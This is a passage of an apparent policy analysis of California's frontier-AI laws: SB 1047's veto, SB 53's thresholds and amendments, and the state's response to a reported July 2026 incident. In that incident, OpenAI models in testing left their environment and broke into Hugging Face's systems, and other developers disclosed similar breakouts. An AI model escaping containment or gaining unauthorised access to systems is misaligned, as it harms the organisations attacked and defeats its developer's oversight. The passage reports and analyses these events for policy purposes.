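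This was a firmer arrangement than the EU's, where the Commission updates its threshold "when necessary". But the agency could change only the compute threshold. The $100 million condition would rise with inflation, and otherwise only the legislature could alter it. No matter how low the agency set the compute threshold, the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

### The votes and the campaign

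The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though Wiener made concessions over the summer.

Besides Calvin's organisation, the sponsors were Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Google, the California Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations also opposed it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of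 their misuse.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worried about how the bill would affect open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer who had done all the proper tests might still be liable for what somebody else did with a modified copy. The August amendments addressed part of this concern by limiting the bill to harms that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled. They could not address all of it because a company can't take back a model it has published.

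The bill's most unusual opponents were members of Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She explained that she rarely commented on state bills but had not expected this one to move so quickly. On 15 August, almost two weeks before the Assembly voted, she and seven other California Democrats (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) urged Newsom to veto it. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected harms such as disinformation and deepfakes.

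Wiener had already answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed out that the legislature was considering some 30 other AI bills, including several on deepfakes and discrimination. He argued against leaving the matter to Congress, writing that apart from the TikTok ban it had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Lofgren's preference for one national rule is reasonable, but it meant waiting for Congress, which has still not passed a law on frontier models.

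### What the polls showed

Both sides cited polls, and their results differed. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* (AIPI, 2024) reports a July survey in which 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, included a question presenting the supporters' argument that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One of the bill's sponsoring organisations publicised a poll by David Binder Research that found 77% in favour, rising to 82% once voters had heard about the bill's main provisions.

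A poll from the bill's opponents put support at 28% and opposition at 46%. Its question, which a forum user reproduced under the headline *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024), described a law under which "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". This was misleading because the bill's duties for developers applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a single model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one.

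Support can fall from 77% to 28% with a change of wording, so most respondents probably had no settled opinion. The best evidence is a survey that AIPI worded with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters were in favour. So a majority of Californians probably wanted something like this bill, but their support for safety tests is little evidence of whether they would have chosen 10^26 as the compute threshold.

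### Newsom's argument against the threshold

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations or by "the system's actual risks". He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

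Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, and both ESM3 and DeepSeek's model would have fallen well below the bill's threshold. But a law that covers only large models leaves the small ones as they were. The veto could have made people safer only if the law would have done some harm, and the only harm he suggested on this point was a false sense of security. That could happen, for example if legislators thought the problem was solved and moved on, but he offered no evidence that it would.

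The bill could also have filled the gap with a separate threshold for biological models, as Biden's order did, or with a power to designate individual models, as in the EU. An earlier version of Wiener's bill included a performance test that would have covered some efficient smaller models, though not a specialised protein model that did badly on general benchmarks. Wiener removed the test after critics complained that the bill was too broad, and Newsom then faulted the bill for covering too few models.

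Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The EU began with this approach of regulating by use, but its limits became clear after ChatGPT was released. A chatbot that helps with homework may also be able to help make a weapon, and its ordinary use would not reveal that. Still, a very large model might turn out to be harmless, and after the committee removed the exemption in June, its developer could not avoid the bill's duties.

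Both objections therefore support adding criteria to a compute threshold, either to cover dangerous small models or to exempt harmless large ones, but they give little reason to do without a threshold.

Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but did not specify how much evidence would be enough. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

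### Who represented Californians

In his statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He argued that the veto left the companies building the most powerful AI with no binding restrictions, only unenforceable voluntary commitments.

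Wiener's complaint about timing is the most relevant to democratic legitimacy. He wrote that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". Newsom had warned against overregulating AI in a speech in the spring but had taken no public position on the bill. Legislators could have restored the performance test or added a threshold for biological models if Newsom had asked in June. By the time he explained his objections, they could only accept the veto or override it.

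Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate by that margin, but its 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly were six short. The legislature has 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to consider a veto (California State Assembly, 2024), and it did not override this one.

The process was democratic in form. Californians elected Newsom statewide, and their constitution gives him a veto so that a legislative majority does not always get its way. But he was in his second and final term, so they could not vote him out over the veto, while most of the legislators who had supported the bill would have to face voters again to stay in politics. Californians had also elected the eight members of Congress, but Congress had no vote on the bill. These three sets of representatives of the same public disagreed, and the polls, though limited as evidence, favoured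 the legislature's position.

In his veto message, Newsom criticized the compute threshold and did not mention the ban on releasing dangerous models. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 and left out the ban.

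## California's SB 53: a law built on an expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he also asked three experts how California should govern the most advanced AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which drew on their report. Legislators mostly followed the experts on what companies should disclose, but followed them much less on how to decide which companies the law covers.

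The group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report on 17 June. It took no position on any bill. Li had opposed SB 1047, yet according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group mostly recommended the measures Newsom had just vetoed, except for making companies liable for harm.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0 when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added duties based on the report on 8 July, after that vote, so the senators' unanimous support was not an endorsement of the compute rules. The final votes, on 12 and 13 September, were 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

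### What the experts said about thresholds

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four kinds of threshold:

- the size of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of the model, in money or training compute;
- the model's performance on tests, for example at finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

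The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Company size is a sensible test if the aim is to spare start-ups, but a law meant to prevent misuse should be based on what the model can do. The report also advises legislators to consider when a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it, because the best test in principle may be useless in practice. A developer learns test results only after training and the number of users only after release, so a legislature can't use the number of users to trigger a duty about training data.

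The group concluded that legislators should not use compute alone, even though it does well on timing. Besides the effect of better training methods, it noted that models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't measure how many people use a model or for what. The newer problems it raised were that companies were shifting compute from training a model to running it, so that it could work longer on each question, and that distillation and artificial training data made the total harder to count. The group said that if legislators used compute at all, they should use it as a simple first filter, as Heim and Koessler had proposed.

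The group was also wary of ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had relatively few employees. A size test might catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Whatever measure legislators chose, the group wanted a way to replace it as well as to change the threshold. It cited the EU's list of alternative criteria and its scientific panel as examples.

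### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 combines two of the measures the group had warned about, compute and company size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois later used much the same definitions.

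The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Under Heim and Koessler's approach, which counts only the main run, the same model would fall below the threshold.

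Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees who report dangers.

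Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, protect unreleased models from theft and involve outside evaluators. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

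The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models also have duties under the law, but they can't be fined under this clause for ignoring them.

The combination answers part of the experts' objection to size tests. The law does not cover a bank that experiments with AI, however rich it is, unless the bank trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. But it also does not cover a small company with an efficient model, and Newsom had raised a similar complaint in his veto message. He still signed SB 53, which suggests that SB 1047's duties had troubled him more than its threshold.

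### A fixed size of harm, but no fixed level of risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
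- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

Wiener's July text put the number of victims at more than 100. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told him at a hearing that this seemed like a lot, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said "we had to pick a number". The Public Press reported that the number was cut to 50 in September, but *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, already includes the cut in its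 amendments.

The legislature decided how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to withhold a model. Each large developer describes in its framework how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do when a model reaches them.

Suppose two companies each build a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. One company's framework permits that risk, while the other's permits only 1 in 100,000. If both release their models, only the second breaks the law, because it has violated its own framework. Real frameworks are more likely to describe capabilities than exact probabilities, but the same problem can arise with capability limits. Stricter commitments therefore expose a company to more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

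SB 53 sets no general red line, unlike SB 1047, which would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable. It can make a company's own red line binding, but the company may change it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Under the July text, a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to explain why. The final law requires summaries of the risk assessments but not an explanation of the decision to release.

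Publishing the frameworks may still have some effect, because outsiders can compare them and, as Transformer suggests, courts could use them in later lawsuits to judge what reasonable care looks like. Anthropic, the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly, told legislators that the bill would legally require practices many companies already followed. Without such a law, it argued, companies might cut back on those practices to compete.

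### From a rule to a recommendation

The July version would have let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year from 2027. The Attorney General would have had to consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law covered them and whether outsiders could verify this. The new definition might have used capabilities instead of compute, but it could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller companies became dangerous, the Attorney General would have had to propose a solution to the legislature.

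Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommends changes to the legislature, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. It has to consider much the same factors, and align its advice with any definition in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. Legislators don't have to vote on the advice, and the threshold stays at 10^26 until they pass a new law. The final law drops the separate duty to report on dangerous smaller developers, although the legislature acknowledges in its findings that such developers may one day need their own law.

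The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's next analysis, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, lists this change among those that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It lists the bill's opponents but doesn't identify whose concerns led to this change. However, the committee's July analysis reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected to this power. They argued that the Attorney General lacked expertise and should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered. They also thought yearly review by a legislative committee might keep the definition up to date without giving away the legislature's authority, but they did not recommend it.

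This letter is the best available explanation for the change, but it is not proof, because the governor's office also took part in the talks and may have had its own reasons. Incident reports also now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately. That office, like the Department of Technology, is part of the governor's administration.

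The trade groups had a democratic argument, since deciding whom a law covers is a serious use of power. But the Attorney General is also elected, and would have had to act within limits the legislature had set. The trade groups also had an interest in a slow procedure, because a threshold that only a new law can change is likely to stay in place longer. SB 53 itself took almost nine months from introduction to signature, even though its sponsor had already spent a year on the subject.

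Legislators also removed their only stated reason for choosing 10^26, and the final law gives none. Wiener's July text included a finding that this threshold captured "the current frontier" and only companies that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The trade groups attacked this reasoning in their letter, and the committee struck the finding when it added a revenue test.

### The other cuts and who wanted them

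The bill was at its strongest after the July hearing. Wiener and his colleagues then weakened it twice, on 29 August and 5 September.

| | After the July hearing | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if it leads to death or injury |
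| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents |

Cutting the audits removed the main way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues had called for independent assessment of risks, and the committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Some commenters on the experts' draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. The July version dealt with this by delaying the audits until 2030. No public document seems to show who persuaded legislators to drop them altogether.

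The change to theft reporting is just as serious. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that someone who steals a model can train away its safeguards. Under the final law, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a safety incident until it has led to death or injury, when it may be too late to prevent the harm. In July 2026, an incident that the law did not cover tested its definitions.

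The cut in penalties was smaller than it looks, because the July version's $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For an unknowing violation without such a risk, that version set a maximum of $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to fix the problem. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period. The trade groups complained that a company might have to pay that much for a paperwork error.

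The revenue test has a clearer origin than most of the changes. The committee took its figure of $100 million from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the July hearing. It wanted to protect start-ups, and it cited the experts' doubts about compute as a reason to add a second test. The increase to $500 million is harder to explain. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies, quoting the experts' warning, had opposed any test based on company size, so the increase did not give them what they had asked for. It helped companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, but the committee didn't say whether any of them had requested it.

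Comparing the trade groups' July letter with the final law better shows their influence. They objected to counting contractors as employees under the whistleblower rules and proposed a separate term covering both, but legislators left contractors out. They suggested excluding publicly available information, federal operations and cases where the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and the final law has exceptions for all three. They asked for a test of intent for misleading statements and got an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But legislators refused them a 60-day period to correct violations and kept the size test. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets federal standards replace only the rules on reporting incidents,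 and only if they are at least roughly as strict.

A match between a letter and a law doesn't show that the letter caused the change, and the people who know have said little. Mebust said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He confirmed that Wiener had talked to the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another of the bill's sponsors, said companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower rules, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

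Wiener told the newspaper that he could not remember many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who had been involved. The legislature publishes no online record of who asks for amendments. The reporters requested files from the Senate Rules Committee, which released letters to other committees but, citing a legal exemption, no direct communication with Wiener or his staff. Californians can see every version of SB 53, which is more than Europeans could see of the AI Act's final negotiations, but not who asked for most of the changes.

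### How many companies the law covered

The Public Press counted five companies above both thresholds when the law was signed on 29 September 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably follow soon. Singer had been a lead writer of the experts' report.

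These counts can both be right, because the law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26. But both rely on outside estimates. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the government that it has crossed the threshold, and companies don't have to disclose training compute in the reports they publish with new models. Bommasani and colleagues had warned, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. Under SB 53 each company makes that decision first, and the Attorney General would have to sue to challenge it.

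## The July 2026 incident that California's law did not cover

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models in internal testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. SB 53 had been in force since January, and OpenAI was one of the handful of companies above both its thresholds, but it had no duty to tell the state about the incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to officials, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold depends mostly on how much harm an incident causes, and not at all on training compute.

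### Why OpenAI had nothing to report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and an event counts as one only if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
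- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July incident fits the loss-of-control description except for its last condition, because the accounts of the break-in mention no injuries. It also nearly fits the catastrophic-risk description, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But the break-in fell far short of the casualties or property damage the law requires for a catastrophe.

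Only the deception clause arguably applies, since it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their willingness to escape. But the published accounts describe the models breaking through technical barriers, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. The state evidently did not think the clause applied.

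Accounts differ on why the law did not cover the incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. This summary omits the deception clause but places the gap in the definition of an incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relays a Politico report that the event fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. She also reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which suggests the incident was not covered because the models were unreleased.

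The statute doesn't support the second explanation. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release, and the duty to report incidents has no exception for internal tests. In addition, one of the two models was already public, according to a Politico article the committee quotes. Release matters for other duties, such as the report a developer publishes with a new model.

None of these accounts attributes the law's failure to cover the incident to the compute threshold. Outsiders can't easily check how much compute was used to train the two models. If either was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report an incident involving it, even a fatal one. But even if both models were above the threshold, the law did not require OpenAI to report this incident.

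The event fell outside the law because a reportable incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 or 10^24 would not have required OpenAI to report it, since the law already covered the company. Much of the argument over these laws has been about which developers to cover, but in July the problem was that California had defined reportable incidents too narrowly.

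SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident if the models had met its compute and cost tests. Under the bill, an event that hurt nobody still counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to inform the Attorney General.

### What a report would have added

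In this case the gap caused little delay. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, twelve days after the hacking began and eight days after it ended, while SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. A mandatory report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public, and the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Californians therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than they would have under the statute.

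But a state can't count on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily, and others took longer to come out. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It published them on 30 July. Meta disclosed a similar breakout, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the Hugging Face hack.

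A wider definition would have required companies to report such events once they knew of them, but it would not have helped with events nobody had noticed. Anthropic seems to have found its three only because it went looking. Catching unnoticed events requires someone to examine the tests as they happen, which is the best argument for the outside evaluators that the state later considered.

### From the incident to a promised law

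The table counts days from 9 July, when the hacking began. Some reports date the incident to late July, when OpenAI disclosed it.

| Date | Step | Days since 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the incident | 12 |
| 10 August | Two Assembly committees hold a hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity | 32 |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 43 |
| 9 September | Mission Local publishes Wiener's criticism of Newsom | 62 |
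| 18 September | Newsom orders recommendations for new rules | 71 |
| 18 November | The state publishes *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | 132 |
| 1 December | Newsom announces a further order | 145 |
| January 2027 | Becerra has promised to start work on legislation | 176 to 206 |

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, was the first major developer to call for changes to it. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development so that a model could not bypass the developer's internal controls.

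OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because the word "could" removes the need for actual harm, but it is narrow in others. It fits the July break-in at Hugging Face almost exactly, but it would not clearly cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's systems, or one that escaped and copied itself to rented computers without accessing anyone's confidential information.

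Wiener, by contrast, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. He has a strong case on incident reporting, for the reason given above. It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, because its ban on dangerous models did not extend to testing, and these models were being tested.

Nine days later Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency had to consider at least four:

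- evaluators from outside organisations, working inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, reports and risk assessments that developers already produce;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would test regularly;
- a definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The last item is further evidence about the legal question, because the governor's lawyers seem to have thought the gap was in the definition of an incident. The order doesn't mention the compute threshold.

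It didn't impose anything on developers either. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that some of these ideas, including the kill switch, were in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. She attributes his change of mind to public alarm, which the hacks had fed, and to warnings from industry insiders.

### What the state report recommends

The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main proposals in the Government Operations Agency's accompanying 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state certifies, would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report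 more kinds of incident and would need a verified procedure for shutting a model down.

Two further proposals would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the press release describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

SB 53 grants no comparable power. It allows a developer to let a model design its successor to any extent, provided the developer makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework, which it can rewrite. According to Constantin, OpenAI is already rewriting its safety rules because of the July incident. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI decides whether they are.

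A cap on recursive self-improvement would be a limit on behaviour that the developer could not revise, and it would apply even if the company had judged the risk acceptable. That makes it a red line in the sense used here, or at least the beginning of one. It would also limit something a compute threshold can't detect. A law that counts operations would treat two training runs of 3 × 10^26 operations the same, even if human researchers designed one and an AI system designed the other.

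Accounts differ on how strict the cap would be. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, read the report as banning recursive self-improvement, while the press release describes a "power to cap" it. If the legislature writes a ban into the statute, elected members will have set the limit themselves, whereas a power to cap would leave an agency to set it later, or perhaps never.

The definition is just as important. If a cap applied only when no human was involved, developers could escape it by having an engineer approve each step, even if the engineer no longer understood the work. A workable rule would need to measure how much of the research people still direct, and there is no agreed way to do that.

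The shutdown power is different because it sets no general limit in advance. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Officials would examine one model in one emergency, then forbid the model's continued operation. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is similar. Under SB 1047, officials would have had to go to court to force a shutdown.

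A shutdown order can stop a model that runs in the developer's own data centres, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. It would also come too late for a four-day attack that nobody notices until the end. The power is therefore most useful alongside the wider reporting duty, since officials can't order a shutdown in an emergency they haven't heard about.

### Which companies to cover

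The recommendation that drew comment on who the rules should cover concerns a company's spending rather than its operations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, agreed with the report that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Its statement is in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions that the Governor of California's office published the next day. Every reaction in it is favourable, so the collection is useful for learning what the report contains but not for predicting how it will fare.

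The change would close a gap in SB 53. A company could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it has anything to sell. It would be a frontier developer, but with no revenue it would escape the heavier duties and couldn't be fined under the law's penalty clause. It may also be under more pressure than an established company to move fast.

The effect on the 10^26 threshold depends on the drafting. If legislators added research spending to revenue as another way to qualify as "large", a company would still have to train a model above 10^26 operations before any of the law applied. If spending could qualify a company by itself, the compute threshold would matter much less. The law would then cover a rich company with a very efficient model, but not a small company like DeepSeek, which was notable for its low costs. The press release goes further than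 either option by mentioning baseline standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, this would remove thresholds for those standards, but it is more likely just loose wording.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists SB 53's criteria for reviewing its definitions. Research spending does well on timing because a company budgets for it in advance. It does worse on verification by outsiders because private companies don't publish full accounts, and a firm with many products has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

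The Department of Technology's first advice on these definitions is due 44 days after the November report. The department is part of the Government Operations Agency, which produced that report, so legislators may get two sets of advice on the definitions from the same part of the governor's administration.

Eight days before the state's report, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also the lead writer of the 2025 experts' report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It presents that choice as open, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. Officials can settle some of this by interpretation, for example by deciding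 what counts towards a model's total compute, but they can't change the thresholds themselves.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, and acting too late may leave people unprotected, so under the law the state trusts companies to manage risks but requires them to show their work and can check it. The July incident is a problem for this defence because it was probably the most informative event of the law's first year, and the law did not require anyone to report it. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last word.

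The people who advise on these rules also move between the state and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Newsom's three original experts, worked on the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another contributor, went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses all of this, and a small field has few experts to draw on. But this means much of the advice reaching legislators comes from a small group, some of whom now work for companies the law regulates.

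### Advice that still needs a vote

Unelected people wrote the state report. Johnson credits the recommendations to the expert panel, while the governor's office names the agency as author and the panel as advisers. The panel had four members: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom decided what they should look into. Their proposals bind companies only if the legislature passes a bill and a governor signs it.

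They also left some of the hardest questions to legislators. Bullock noted that the report does not settle who selects the verification organisations or who pays them. If developers do both, a verifier that finds too many problems may lose its customers. No verifiers officially exist yet, because Newsom signed the law creating a framework for them only in September, and his order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements.

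Voters had little chance to choose between these policies. On the day Newsom signed his order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither candidate to succeed him would commit to firm policies on AI safety. After winning in November, Xavier Becerra, the Democrat, called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the legislature from January. He has a mandate to govern, but Californians did not elect him for his position on shutdown orders, because he had not taken one.

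Newsom meanwhile tried to speed up new AI rules before leaving office. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, notes that Newsom did not name the four. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace the development of AI.

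Newsom would prefer a special session, in which a law could take effect immediately. But a new legislature takes office on 7 December, and Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely to call a special session, if anyone does. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session without the two-thirds majority needed for an urgent law would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the break-in.

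Becerra has said he wants "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority" in law. His list does not include the cap on recursive self-improvement.

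## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: rewriting and copying a threshold

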